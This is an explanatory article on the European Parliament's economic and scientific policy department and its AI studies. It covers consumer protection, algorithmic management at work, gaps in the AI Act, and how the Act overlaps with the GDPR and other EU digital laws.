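# The European Parliament's economic and scientific policy department and its studies on artificial intelligence

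## What the policy department was and how its studies are made

The Policy Department for Economic, Scientific and Quality of Life Policies was a research unit in the secretariat of the European Parliament, the elected legislature of the European Union. It supplied studies and briefings to several of Parliament's committees, including those on industry, research and energy (ITRE), the internal market and consumer protection (IMCO), and employment and social affairs (EMPL). Its own staff wrote some of the studies and briefings, and outside experts wrote others under contract. Parliament has since reorganised its secretariat, and three successor units now do this work for ITRE, IMCO and EMPL.

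The studies on artificial intelligence (AI) from the department and its successors support two positions that are in tension: that EU law protects consumers and workers too little against AI systems, and that overlapping rules hold European AI companies back. Both are relevant to the AI Act, the EU's general regulation on AI, which came into force in August 2024 and which the EU revised in 2026. How much a study can help resolve this tension depends a good deal on who requested it and who wrote it.

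### How Parliament makes law, and why it wants its own experts

An EU law normally starts as a proposal from the European Commission, the EU's executive. The proposal goes to Parliament and to the Council, which is made up of ministers from the member states. The two have equal weight, and Runfeldt (2013), in *An organisational perspective on the staff in the European Parliament*, compares them to the two chambers of one legislature. Each can amend the text, which becomes law only when both agree on the same wording. For the AI Act, this process took a little over three years, from April 2021 to June 2024.

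Parliament does most of its legislative work in committee. The committee responsible picks one of its members, the rapporteur, to draft amendments. The committee votes on them, and then the full Parliament votes. Negotiators from Parliament and the Council then usually settle the final wording with the Commission in closed meetings called trilogues.

A committee can change a proposal sensibly only if it understands it about as well as the officials who drafted it. *Parliament restructures, to better negotiate with Commission and Council* (Pavese, 2024) puts Parliament's staff at about 8,000 and the Commission's at over 32,000. Officials in Parliament told Pavese they found it almost impossible to analyse the Commission's proposals in full.

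The four-to-one ratio is a rough guide to a real gap, but it doesn't mean that the Commission has four experts for every one in Parliament. According to *The European Parliament Secretariat in Perspective* (De Feo and Jacobs, 2022), a quarter of Parliament's administration does purely linguistic work, and more than a third looks after personnel, buildings, computers and similar services. Only about 17% directly supports the members (MEPs). But that count leaves out the political groups, which had 1,135 posts in 2021, and the MEPs' accredited assistants. There were 2,024 assistants at the end of 2024, according to the European Parliament's *Discharge 2024* (2026), its yearly resolution on its own accounts. The Commission also has translators and personnel managers.

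Much of the information MEPs receive comes from people or institutions with a stake in the outcome. De Feo and Jacobs describe a long-standing wish for information that does not come from the Commission, national administrations or lobbyists. Runfeldt likewise treats Parliament's staff as a source of expertise that competes with the executive's.

### From a committee's request to a published study

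Each political group has a coordinator in every committee, and the coordinators together decide which outside studies the committee will request. The policy department then finds the researchers and oversees their work. The European Parliament's *Policy departments and other sources of expertise available to committees* describes this official procedure.

In practice, the idea for a study often starts with the researchers. Iain Watt, who ran a sister department for structural and cohesion policies, described the process to a conference of parliamentary librarians in *A Policy Department of the European Parliament* (Watt, 2015). He said his staff looked ahead for coming legislation and proposed research, and the committees revised these proposals, added their own and chose among them. A committee's "request" was therefore often for a study his department had suggested. The department could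 produce texts without a formal request, but rarely did.

Watt's department had eleven research administrators and one seconded national expert for five committees, which partly explains why it bought so much research from outside. Its own specialists produced roughly half of what it published, and outsiders wrote the rest, mostly longer pieces. The department chose them through a public competition for the individual study, through a framework contract (a standing agreement with firms that have already won a competition) or, for small jobs, by inviting a tender. A large study could take six months to put under contract and another six or more to write, so a committee had to guess about a year ahead what it would need to know. That is a long time in AI. ChatGPT came out nineteen months after the Commission proposed the AI Act, and a study ordered at the start of 2022 could easily have gone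 to print without mentioning it.

*Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework* (2025) is a good example of the department's studies. ITRE requested it, and Hans Graux, Krzysztof Garstka and Nayana Murali wrote it for the law firm Timelex, with Jonathan Cave and Maarten Botterman of the consultancy GNKS Consult. Julie Pellegrin of CSIL handled quality assurance. The title pages list Matteo Ciucci as the administrator responsible at Parliament. The authors finished the manuscript in September 2025, and the policy department published it in October.

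Pellegrin is listed as an author, which suggests that CSIL was part of the contractors' team and not an independent referee. In 2015 Watt mentioned internal reviews, a plagiarism check and peer review by independent outside experts. The title pages do not show which of these the ITRE study went through. The study's introduction gives the AI Act's timetable twice, in consecutive paragraphs with nearly the same content. The repetition is harmless, but whatever checks were made did not catch it, and Parliament's name on a cover does not guarantee that anyone there vetted the text line by line.

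The committee that requests a study also shapes its question. ITRE asked how the AI Act interacts with other EU digital laws, with a competitive European AI industry as the stated objective, rather than asking for an evaluation of the Act. Graux and colleagues therefore focused on legislation within ITRE's remit and left topics such as liability for harm from AI to the work of other committees. One of their three research questions was how overlaps and inconsistencies between the laws impede industry, which assumes that they do. A committee responsible for employment would be unlikely to have worded the question that way, so some of the disagreement between studies may come from what each committee wanted to know. Watt recognised the general problem and listed the tension between tailoring studies to committees and having a reputation for impartiality among his department's difficulties.

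The studies carry a disclaimer. The one in the ITRE study states that the opinions are the sole responsibility of the authors and do not necessarily represent Parliament's official position. The same wording appears nearly four years earlier in *Identification and assessment of existing and draft EU legislation* (Codagnone, 2022), a study for AIDA, Parliament's temporary committee on artificial intelligence. The disclaimer in *A Digital Omnibus* (European Parliament, 2026), a study for IMCO, is slightly firmer and states that the opinions are the authors' alone and that readers should not take them as representative of Parliament's position.

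A presentation at a committee meeting usually follows, but no further step is required. MEPs do not vote on a study, and a rapporteur may base amendments on it or not read it at all.

### Where the department came from and what replaced it

Parliament has had researchers since about 1953, when it was still the assembly of the European Coal and Steel Community. For a long time they had their own directorate-general, the largest kind of unit in the secretariat. According to De Feo and Jacobs, it declined because most of the committees' staff moved from Luxembourg to Brussels while many of the researchers stayed behind, away from the people who needed their knowledge. Parliament later abolished the directorate-general in a reform called Raising the Game, moving some of its functions to the library and others to new policy departments alongside the committees.

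Watt dates this change to 2004–05. From then on, the researchers worked almost exclusively for committees, and each committee had an expertise budget for buying outside research. This budget averaged €100,000 per committee in 2005 and, ten years later, €300,000 per committee for the five that Watt was responsible for. By then there were five policy departments, which together covered all of Parliament's committees. The economic and scientific department served ITRE, IMCO, EMPL, and the economic affairs and environment committees. It also worked for AIDA, which finished in 2022.

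The department belonged to the Directorate-General for Internal Policies. In September 2024 Parliament's Bureau, which consists mainly of the President and Vice-Presidents, decided to split that directorate-general into four, according to the European Parliament's *Report on Budgetary and Financial Management* (2025). Pavese reported at the time that the Conference of Presidents, which brings together the leaders of the political groups, had approved the package. The Conference may well have been involved, since it had adopted a wider set of parliamentary reforms the previous December, but organising the secretariat is the Bureau's job, and the official report is the safer authority. The split was meant to let staff specialise, which officials hoped would help them deal with the Commission's proposals. Parliament promised to manage the change within its existing posts and budget.

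The new structure took effect around the start of 2025. The exact day is unclear because the official report gives the date of the decision but not the date it was carried out. The best evidence is that Agnieszka Walter-Drop has led one of the four new bodies since January 2025, according to the European Parliament's *Directorate-General for Cohesion, Agriculture and Social Policies*. Studies for ITRE, IMCO or EMPL from 2024 or earlier are therefore the old department's work, while the ITRE study of October 2025 comes from a successor.

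ITRE now uses the Policy Department for Transformation, Innovation and Health, which also serves the committees on the environment and on public health. IMCO uses the Policy Department for Economy and Growth. Both departments belong to the Directorate-General for Economy, Transformation and Industry. EMPL, which used to share researchers with ITRE, now uses the Policy Department for Transport, Employment and Social Affairs in Walter-Drop's directorate-general. Reference numbers can help readers tell the successor departments apart. The 2026 study for IMCO, for example, has a number that begins with ECTI/A/IMCO, which stands for the directorate-general, the department and the committee.

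### Other research services, and the phrase "a European Parliament study"

Two other bodies in Parliament publish research on AI, and their texts are easy to confuse with those of the policy departments. One is the European Parliamentary Research Service (EPRS), which dates from 2013. The other is the Panel for the Future of Science and Technology (STOA), a group of 27 MEPs. A unit inside EPRS carries out STOA's studies.

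| | Who asks | Who writes | What results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy departments | A committee, through its coordinators | Outside experts or the department's staff | Studies, analyses and briefings on the committee's current business |
| EPRS | Mainly individual MEPs; committees too, above all for impact assessments; sometimes nobody | Mostly its own staff | Confidential briefings for MEPs, public overviews of EU policy, evaluations of laws |
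| STOA | The panel of MEPs, which guides the work | The unit in EPRS, often with outside researchers | In-depth studies of technologies and their longer-term effects, and workshops |

The main difference between EPRS and the other two is that EPRS tries to anticipate what MEPs will want and writes before they ask, whereas a policy department normally waits for a committee's approval. Some of its output also never becomes public. The European Parliament's *Sources* lists tailored confidential briefings among the products of its Members' Research Service. Committees can turn to EPRS too, which blurs the boundary between it and the policy departments, and De Feo and Jacobs thought it an open question how the two would coexist. STOA's work is less closely tied to individual bills, though it too claims a part in the AI Act. According to STOA's own account, the European Science-Media Hub's *STOA's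 key work on artificial intelligence in the European Parliament's legislative term*, its work fed into Parliament's discussions in preparation for the law.

The press may call a text from any of these bodies "a European Parliament study", and sometimes presents it as the opinion of Parliament itself. For example, when the ITRE study of October 2025 was published, Agence Europe's news item *AI Act, GDPR, DMA* ran under a headline in which the European Parliament "warns" about the complexity of digital rules, and it named the ITRE committee as the publisher. The warning came from five outside authors, not from Parliament. The committee had requested their study, and the policy department had published it with a disclaimer at the front.

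The Policy Department for Justice, Civil Liberties and Institutional Affairs commissioned Nicola Lucchi's *Generative AI and Copyright* (July 2025) at the request of the Committee on Legal Affairs. The study deals with the poor fit between how developers train AI models and EU copyright law's exceptions for text and data mining. Because it is a policy department study, and not one from EPRS or STOA, readers could mistake it for the work of the department for economic and scientific policies or of the three units that took over that department's work for ITRE, IMCO and EMPL. Parliament's website gives the author as "Nicola Lucchi, Serra Hunter", but Lucchi is almost certainly the only author, since Serra Húnter is the name of a Catalan programme that funds university posts.

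## The case for stronger protection of consumers and workers

The argument for more protection starts from a difference in knowledge between traders and consumers. Traders have always known their goods better than their customers do, and Sartor (2020), in *New aspects and challenges in consumer protection*, argues that online traders may now also know far more about their customers than the customers know about them. Giovanni Sartor, a professor at the European University Institute in Florence, wrote the study for IMCO in April 2020, a year before the Commission proposed the AI Act.

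### From predicting consumers to steering them

Search engines and social networks are free to use because advertisers pay for them, so their owners have good reason to record whatever users do. Machine learning finds correlations in these records between what people bought, visited or liked and how they responded to advertisements. The system then shows a new customer whatever worked on similar people, observes the result and adjusts. A trader who can predict which message will get a response can trigger that response by sending the message.

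An advertisement can succeed because the customer would still want the product after thinking about it, or because it exploits an anxiety, a gambling habit or the fear of missing a bargain. The system optimises only for purchases, so it will exploit a weakness as readily as it meets a need. Sartor calls such systems amoral rather than immoral. The same data can also reveal the most a particular person would pay, which lets the trader charge that price.

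The study is a legal analysis and doesn't measure how often any of this happens. Its discussion of manipulation is mostly about what traders could do. That is reason enough to ask whether the law would catch manipulation, but it doesn't show how much harm consumers were suffering in 2020.

The advertising relies on an exchange of personal data for free services, and Sartor found that EU law had not settled whether this exchange is allowed. If personal data are tradable property, the law should ensure that consumers get a fair deal, in money or worthwhile services, perhaps through organisations that bargain on their behalf. If personal data are inalienable, like a vote, which nobody may sell, then a website may not make tracking a condition of access, and on the strictest view may not even offer a discount for it. The website may collect only the data it needs for a service the user wants.

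EU legislation supported both models. Two consumer directives give contractual rights to people who supply personal data instead of paying, which seems to recognise a market in data. But under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, consent is presumed not to be free if a company demands it for a service that could do without the data. Sartor proposed applying both sets of rules in the consumer's favour, so that if the consent is invalid, the company has processed the data unlawfully and the consumer still keeps the contractual rights.

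This helps the individual consumer without settling whether the business model is legal. He goes further in recommending that consumers always be able to refuse tracking that a requested service doesn't need, and that those who refuse keep their access to free services, with advertisements matched to the page they are reading. These recommendations make up most of the inalienable model, though he presents the choice as open.

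Sartor made twelve recommendations. Among other things, he wanted lawmakers to specify when traders may not charge people different prices, and he wanted consumers to know when a company is profiling them. He also wanted consumer organisations to be able to bring collective claims. In some recommendations he asked only for guidance. For instance, he thought the existing ban on aggressive commercial practices clearly applied to automated systems, and that traders and courts mainly needed examples.

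Four of the twelve concern illegal content that users post on platforms. Sartor was writing with the Digital Services Act in mind, the EU's law on online platforms, which the Commission proposed that December. Under rules from 2000, platforms were not liable for illegal posts they didn't know about. He wanted this protection to cover search engines and social networks that actively rank and filter content, but not platforms that had failed to take reasonable precautions. These might include AI filters, with a human normally making the final decision because software can mistake satire for insult.

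Sartor also wanted consumers to have their own AI tools to counter those used by companies. His main example is Claudette, a system that detects unfair clauses in online contracts. Its developers trained it on more than a hundred contracts in which people had marked and classified such clauses, and used a similar method for privacy policies. Sartor gives no figures for its accuracy, and he recommends public support for such tools although his own university hosts Claudette's website. Still, the idea has aged well, since anyone can now check terms of service with a general-purpose chatbot, which in 2020 took a purpose-built system.

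### Gaps in the proposed AI Act

By January 2022 there was a draft AI Act to examine. Codagnone, Giovanni Liva and Teresa Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell wrote an overview of EU digital law and its gaps at AIDA's request. They catalogued the laws by policy area, analysed how the main ones fitted together and sorted the gaps into three classes. The first were gaps the Commission had identified and for which legislation was on the way, the second were gaps it had identified but nothing had followed, and the third were gaps nobody had addressed.

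The draft was changing as they worked. They compared the Commission's proposal with a compromise text that the Council's presidency had put forward on 29 November 2021. These are the gaps they found in the scope of the Act:

| Subject | Gap in the Commission's proposal | Council text of November 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Social scoring | Ban covers public authorities only | Extends the ban to private companies |
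| Biometric identification | Ban covers only real-time use in public spaces for law enforcement | Slightly widens the exceptions for police |
| Military AI | Outside the Act | Still outside, with national security as the reason |
| Research | Unclear whether the Act applies | Exempts basic research, but not research that may lead to a product |
| General-purpose AI | Duties depend on a purpose, which such a system may not have | Covers such a system once someone markets it for a regulated purpose |
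| Insurance | Scoring of customers not on the high-risk list | Adds it to the list |
| Updates to the high-risk list | List may fall behind the technology | Allows 24 months between reviews |
| Definition of AI | Techniques missing from a list may escape the Act | Negotiators still divided over how wide it should be |
| Low-risk systems that prove dangerous | No remedy except to add the use to the high-risk list | No change noted |
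| Systems with both high-risk and other uses | No rule on which duties apply | No change noted |

Codagnone and his co-authors point out that leaving something out of a law may be a deliberate political choice, and they treat the military exclusion as one.

Social scoring means rating people on their behaviour or character, so that those with low scores get worse treatment. The EU's data protection authorities called for a ban on social scoring by private companies, arguing in June 2021 that social media and cloud companies could also do it, using vast amounts of data over long periods. Codagnone and his co-authors report this argument and observe that the Council's text seemed to be closing the gap, yet their summary table lists social scoring as "identified but not addressed". They are also inconsistent on insurance, writing in the chapter that the Council's text would fill the gap but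 listing it in the table as never addressed by anyone. An MEP who read only the table would have thought the draft weaker than it was.

The proposal also gave people harmed by an AI system no specific remedies. A victim who relied on the EU's product liability rules would have to prove the damage, a defect and the causal link between them, which is difficult when the system is opaque and several companies have contributed to it. The study mentions a suggestion from an expert group set up by the Commission that a company unable to produce logs of what its system did should have to prove that the system was not at fault. It was unclear whether a breach of the AI Act would help a victim in court.

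The transparency rules covered only some algorithms. One law applied to rankings on online marketplaces, another to recommender systems on very large platforms, and the GDPR to decisions made without any human involvement. A company could avoid the GDPR's rule on automated decisions by having a person take part in each one.

Four of the study's six recommendations are mainly for lawmakers to clarify how the different laws fit together, partly to spare small companies unnecessary cost. Another is to revise the liability rules, and only the one on remedies would clearly add a new protection to the AI Act.

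### How many workers software manages

Leaving a job is usually harder than leaving a website, so AIDA also looked at working conditions. RAND Europe, a research institute, wrote a study on them for the committee in June 2021, using 25 sources and five interviews, and its findings were mixed. STOA's 2022 study was more pessimistic. It concluded that better conditions would be the exception, and RAND had too little evidence to rule that out.

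*Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (De Micheli, Dente and colleagues, 2025) added more data in October 2025. EPRS, rather than a policy department, commissioned the study to help EMPL prepare a request for legislation. It examined algorithmic management, the use of automated systems to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, or to support managers who do so. The study combined a review of the literature and the law with interviews, four case studies and statistical modelling.

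Using the 2024 European Working Conditions Survey, they found that 42.3% of EU workers were exposed to algorithmic management, ranging from 27% in Greece to 70% in Denmark. They estimated that the share could rise to 55.5% in the medium term.

The starting figure depends heavily on the question asked. A Eurobarometer poll gives 51.3% of workers, while a survey of enterprises suggests only 14.5% of firms use algorithmic management. These numbers can all be roughly right, since large firms use it more often and employ more people. Algorithmic management also covers very different experiences. In the same 2024 survey, a computer program monitored the performance of 26.5% of workers, and a computer system allocated tasks to 27.4%. The 42.3% probably includes anyone with at least one such experience, so it shouldn't be read as the share of Europeans whose boss is an algorithm. De Micheli and colleagues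 advise caution with the surveys, and they found that most current systems assist human managers rather than replace them.

The study forecasts that if the EU does nothing, growing exposure will slightly increase stress and measurably reduce work-life balance, autonomy and rest. The estimated effects come from the 2024 survey, and it's hard to tell from this kind of data whether the software causes stress or stressful workplaces are more likely to install it. I therefore put more weight on the legal part of the study than on the forecast.

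The legal argument is that the strongest protections cover relatively few people. The Platform Work Directive of 2024 gives people who work through digital platforms, such as delivery riders, rights to explanations, human review and consultation about automated systems. Most other workers have no equivalent rights. The GDPR relies partly on individual consent, which means little when an employer asks for it. The AI Act requires companies to assess how some high-risk systems affect fundamental rights, but it largely exempts private employers from this duty.

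De Micheli and colleagues compared three responses. A non-binding recommendation would be cheap but would protect workers unevenly. Amending five existing directives could close most of the gaps, but would create legal uncertainty and costs even for companies that don't use algorithmic management. They preferred a new law specifically on algorithmic management, which they thought would cover the gaps at a lower cost. The study belongs to *Cost of non-Europe*, a series on the costs of EU inaction, so their preference for EU legislation is unsurprising.

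### Parliament's request and the Commission's answer

Parliament can ask the Commission to propose a law, and EMPL's rapporteur, Andrzej Buła of the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), had drafted a report asking for a directive on algorithmic management. All the political groups in the committee supported a draft regulatory framework by 15 July 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Algorithmic management at work*. De Micheli and colleagues didn't finish their manuscript until October, so their study may have affected the details but probably wasn't the reason the committee wanted a law.

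The full Parliament adopted the request on 17 December 2025 by 451 votes to 45, with 153 abstentions. Before the final vote, the EPP won an amendment that deleted the word "legislative", so Parliament asked only for a "proposal", according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament called on European Commission for a ‘proposal’*, a correction to its first report. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU lawmakers send mixed messages on new rules for AI*, thought the resulting ambiguity was unlikely to end a deadlock inside the Commission over whether to include such rules in its planned Quality Jobs Act.

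Legally, the deletion changed very little. The resolution, the European Parliament's *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), shares its title with the EPRS study and still cites the treaty article under which the EU adopts directives on working conditions. An annex sets out eleven recommendations for the content of the proposal, and they resemble the outline of a bill:

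- Employers would have to tell workers in writing about the systems they use, and consult them before introducing systems that directly affect pay, evaluation, tasks or working time.
- Workers could demand an explanation of important decisions that an algorithm had made or substantially influenced, and could ask for a review if they thought the decision infringed their rights.
- Only a human could decide to hire, dismiss or discipline someone, or to change their pay.
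- Employers could not process data on workers' emotions or off-duty behaviour, or try to predict who will join a union.

The list of bans is too broad. It extends to all biometric data and every category that the GDPR treats as sensitive, including health. Taken literally, it would stop an employer from recording who is off sick.

The same resolution contains much of the opposing case. Parliament asked the Commission to assess the effects on competitiveness and small businesses before proposing anything, and to avoid overlap with existing law. The resolution may have won its broad majority partly because MEPs on either side could find their own concerns in the text.

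The Commission had three months to announce what it would do or give reasons for refusing, according to ITPro's *EU lawmakers want to limit the use of ‘algorithmic management’ systems*. The European Commission's *Quality in employment and working conditions* (2026) records that it replied by letter on 10 March 2026. In the letter, the Commission welcomed Parliament's aims and said that EU action should also support the adoption of AI at work, but it did not commit to legislation. A parliamentary source quoted by Agence Europe called the reply "real doublespeak".

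The prospects had improved by the end of November. According to *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026), Roxana Mînzatu, an executive vice-president of the Commission, hoped the Commission would adopt the Quality Jobs Act, with a chapter on algorithmic management, in early December 2026.

### Whether existing law is enough

Employers' groups had asked Parliament to reject the annex altogether. In DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint statement on the European Parliament’s INL on AI at work* (2025), issued five days before the vote, they argued that the AI Act, the GDPR and existing labour and social law already provide a comprehensive framework for AI in employment.

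Labour law specialists Antonio Aloisi and Valerio De Stefano accept that the AI Act, the GDPR and the Platform Work Directive each protect workers, but argue that none of these laws covers every algorithmic management tool in conventional employment. A scheduling system can handle personal data as the GDPR requires and still set unreasonable targets or unfair shifts. Aloisi and De Stefano want a common minimum of rights and collective bargaining over how employers design and introduce these systems. They cite an OECD experiment in which consulting workers improved job quality without losing the productivity gains. The experiment covered only three German firms, so its results are encouraging but not conclusive.

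A stronger argument for the employers is that it was too early to judge. The AI Act was not yet fully applicable when Parliament voted, as the resolution acknowledges, and some of the gaps may prove smaller once authorities enforce it. I think this argument works for problems of enforcement or unclear wording, but not for the safeguards in the Platform Work Directive, because enforcement will not extend them to a warehouse worker or a bank clerk whom the directive does not cover.

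## The case for fewer overlapping rules

A law on algorithmic management would add to the EU digital rules that companies already have to follow. The studies for ITRE look at AI from these companies' perspective. The department gave the committee a paper on European leadership in AI in 2018. A study of nearly a hundred pages followed in June 2020, when the Commission had raised the possibility of an AI law but not yet proposed one.

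### Europe's strengths and weaknesses in 2020

Eager, Whittle and colleagues (2020), in *Opportunities of Artificial Intelligence*, compared the EU with the United States and China. They judged the EU and the US roughly equal in talent and research, with China behind both. Europe's weaknesses were venture capital, hardware and the practical use of AI. They expected the EU to do well in industries where it was already strong, such as cars, healthcare, energy and agriculture, and thought growing amounts of industrial data would help.

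This ranking is now out of date. The figures on talent and research papers date from 2017, and a forecast that labour productivity would rise by 11–37% by 2035 predates ChatGPT. In 2024, US institutions produced 40 notable AI models, Chinese institutions 15 and European institutions 3, according to Stanford University figures that Graux and colleagues quote.

The study also includes a checklist for MEPs to use on new AI legislation, which builds on the Commission's guidelines for assessing laws. MEPs would check whether a law's objectives are suitable, how its benefits and risks trade off, what unintended consequences it might have, whether it fits with existing legislation and whether it takes different levels of risk into account. The checklist is sensible, but MEPs would still have to decide how much risk to accept in exchange for how much growth.

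Eager and colleagues recommended further research on how AI and the GDPR interact. ITRE received that research five years later, in a study that covers much more than the GDPR.

### Nine sets of rules alongside the AI Act

Graux and colleagues compared the AI Act with eight other laws and with the New Legislative Framework, the EU's common system for product safety, which includes the CE mark. They sorted their findings into overlaps, gaps and inconsistencies. Eight of the 28 entries in their annex concern the GDPR, more than for any other law.

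Some of the problems between the AI Act and the GDPR are duplication. Both laws require companies to keep records, secure their systems and inform people about automated decisions, although the GDPR mostly does this by giving individuals rights and the AI Act mostly by setting requirements for design and use.

A contradiction between the laws is more serious. To test whether a system discriminates, its developer may need data on people's ethnicity or health, which the AI Act allows developers of high-risk systems to use for this purpose. Graux and colleagues point out that this permission is not in itself a legal basis under the GDPR, so a developer who tests carefully for bias could be breaking privacy law. People also have a right to have their data erased, but no workable method exists for removing one person's data from a model already trained on it, and neither law solves this problem.

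The study's findings on the other eight sets of rules are less dramatic:

| Rules | What they cover | How they interact with the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Data Act | Access to data from connected products; switching between cloud providers | Moving data to another provider may break the audit trail that the AI Act requires; two authorities may demand the same dataset |
| Data Governance Act | Intermediaries that help others share data | Little real overlap; intermediaries might help AI developers manage training data |
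| Digital Services Act | Online platforms and search engines | Parallel duties to assess risks and label AI-generated content |
| Digital Markets Act | The most powerful platforms, or "gatekeepers" | Could restrict how gatekeepers use customers' data and promote their own AI |
| Cybersecurity Act | Voluntary security certificates | A certificate would cover only the security part of the AI Act, and none exists for AI |
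| Cyber Resilience Act | Security of digital products | Meeting its standards mostly satisfies the AI Act's security rules; unclear for products that combine AI with other components |
| NIS2 Directive | Security in critical sectors such as energy and health | Separate incident reports, with different deadlines |
| New Legislative Framework | Product safety | The AI Act belongs to it, but general-purpose models do not fit its logic |

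The table makes the problem look bigger than it is. Graux and colleagues themselves describe the overlap between the AI Act and the Digital Services Act on risk management as very narrow. When they wrote, the Commission had not designated any AI service under the Digital Markets Act. The AI Act also allows companies to combine the risk management it requires with what they already do under other EU laws.

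Incident reporting is a better example of real duplication. If hackers attack an AI system in a hospital, the hospital may have to report the attack to the cybersecurity authorities, alert the system's developer or the authority responsible for AI, and notify the data protection authority if patient data leaked.

### A bank with two assessments to write

The study's most developed example of duplication is the impact assessment, a document in which an organisation sets out the risks of a system and how it will deal with them. Graux and colleagues use the example of a public employer's recruitment software, but a private bank that scores loan applicants with AI faces the same duplication.

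The GDPR requires the bank to carry out a data protection impact assessment, because it evaluates people by automated means and bases important decisions on the result. Under Article 27 of the AI Act, the bank must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. This duty applies mainly to public bodies and companies that provide public services, but it also covers companies that use AI to judge individuals' creditworthiness or to price their life and health insurance. The obligations for high-risk systems of this kind start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Orrick's summary of the revised Act, *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

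| | Data protection assessment (GDPR) | Fundamental rights assessment (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the system | What data the bank processes, how and why | How the system fits into lending, for how long and how often the bank will use it |
| Justification | Why the processing is necessary and proportionate | No separate requirement |
| Risks | Risks to the rights of people whose data the bank processes | Risks to everyone the system is likely to affect |
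| Safeguards | Measures to reduce the risks | Human oversight, and what the bank will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain |
| Authority | The bank consults the data protection authority if a high risk remains | The bank notifies the market surveillance authority of the results |

In both documents, the bank describes the same system and applicants, and has to deal with the risk that the system will turn down reliable borrowers because they live in poor neighbourhoods. The GDPR assessment also requires the bank to justify using data such as an applicant's shopping history at all, which the AI Act assessment does not. Only the AI Act assessment clearly covers people whose data the bank doesn't hold, such as a rejected applicant's family, who would have lived in the house.

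The bank doesn't have to write all of this twice. Under Article 27(4) of the AI Act, if the data protection assessment already meets one of the requirements, the fundamental rights assessment complements it. The bank can start from its GDPR document and add what is missing, such as the period of use, the other people affected and the complaints procedure. Article 27 also lets the bank rely on earlier assessments, including the developer's, and requires the AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI, to provide a template questionnaire.

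Graux and colleagues mention that the AI Act assessment complements the GDPR one, but they don't discuss Article 27(4) or how much work it might save. This omission is significant because their summary of the frictions between the laws starts with the two assessments. One of their main proposals, a joint template from the AI Office and the EU's data protection board, would largely put into practice what Article 27(4) already allows.

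Article 27(4) leaves other difficulties unresolved. The bank still answers to two authorities, which may disagree. The two laws also define high risk differently. Under the GDPR, it depends on the likelihood and severity of harm in the particular case, while the AI Act lists high-risk uses. A system can therefore be high-risk under one law but not the other.

Updates to the scoring system create another difficulty. Both laws require the bank to review or update its assessment when relevant circumstances change, though Graux and colleagues consider it unclear whether and when the bank must redo its two assessments after the developer changes the system. The practical problem, as they also note, is that the bank may not be able to see or understand what the developer has changed.

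Two assessments are not necessarily wasteful. Graux and colleagues accept that harmonising them could blur the different protections each law offers. They also criticise the AI Act for requiring its assessment in too few cases, which is an argument for more regulation. The revised AI Act keeps both assessments. *AI Omnibus*, an analysis by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), explains that the bank may now cross-reference its data protection assessment but must still assess the impact on fundamental rights before using the system. ECNL opposed replacing the fundamental rights assessment with the data protection one because organisations don't publish data protection assessments and, in practice, these don't fully cover fundamental rights.

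### General-purpose models and the AI Office

The Commission's 2021 proposal didn't mention general-purpose models, and its use-based rules didn't suit them, so the negotiators later added a separate chapter.

Graux and colleagues explain that every provider of a general-purpose model must document how it trained and tested the model, give other developers the information they need to build on it, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source models are exempt from some of these duties.

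Providers of models with "systemic risk" have stricter duties. They must test the models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from attack. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a measure of total computation, but providers can try to rebut this presumption. Providers can demonstrate compliance by signing a voluntary code of practice, which more than 25 had done when the study came out.

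Graux and colleagues call the computing threshold arguably arbitrary and likely to become outdated, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek, which claims much lower training costs. They suggest linking systemic risk to the Digital Markets Act's concept of a gatekeeper, because both categories depend on a "market threshold". The comparison is poor because gatekeeper status depends on turnover and users, whereas the computing threshold is a rough measure of what a model can do. A start-up far too small to be a gatekeeper could still release a dangerous model. They also suggest supervising AI companies somewhat as regulators supervise banks, by looking for those on which many others depend. This would at least not be limited to companies with large sales.

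The overlap with platform law is limited for now. A company that offers both a social network and an unrelated AI model has separate duties for each. If it provides a model with systemic risk as part of a very large platform or search engine, it may have to assess the same risks under both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act. But the AI Act presumes that a platform that manages its risks under the Digital Services Act has met the corresponding duties, unless significant new risks appear. Graux and colleagues considered such combined services possible but less common. That judgement may soon be out of date, since they also report that Google Search already includes its Gemini model by default.

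The Digital Markets Act could have larger consequences. Some chatbots might qualify as "virtual assistants", one of the services for which the Commission can designate a company as a gatekeeper. Depending on how it applied the rules, the Commission could then stop the company from training models on its customers' inputs or favouring its own AI services.

A study of foundation models would have been most useful to MEPs in 2022 and 2023, when they were negotiating these rules. It is unclear whether the department gave them anything more detailed than the January 2022 study for AIDA before the negotiations ended. Graux and colleagues don't cite any such study, but that is only weak evidence that none exists, since they cite just one other policy department study on any subject. The 2025 study on generative AI and copyright came from a different department.

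Graux and colleagues doubt that the AI Office, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models, has enough independence or resources. It has no legal personality and depends on the Commission for its management, staff and money. The Act guarantees budgets for national authorities but not for the AI Office, which must also compete with AI companies for experts. The industry could also have too much influence on the codes of practice it helps to write, and Parliament has little say over them.

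The study proposes clearer responsibilities for the office, an assessment of its funding needs and rules on conflicts of interest for those who draft the codes. In the long term, the EU could turn the office into a more independent agency. These proposals are meant to strengthen enforcement and would fit equally well in a study calling for stricter regulation of AI.

### From joint guidance to a different rulebook

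The short-term recommendations require no change in the law. Regulators would coordinate their guidance, issue joint templates and clarify points such as whether the Data Act gives customers any right to a model's parameters. These measures are cheap and easy to reverse, and they address the duplication that is best documented in the study.

In the medium term, Graux and colleagues would amend the legislation to simplify the test for high-risk systems and lighten the duties of organisations that use them. At present, a hundred banks using the same scoring system in the same way would each have to assess it. They propose borrowing the "block exemption" from competition law, so that a bank that followed a standard set of precautions would be exempt from some of the obligations. Heavily regulated industries might get their own rules.

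The long-term proposal has a horizon of about twenty years. The EU would first agree on common principles for digital regulation and then apply the same broad laws to all digital products, with no separate AI Act or Data Act. Each country would ideally have a single digital regulator, and guidance agreed at EU level would override national guidance.

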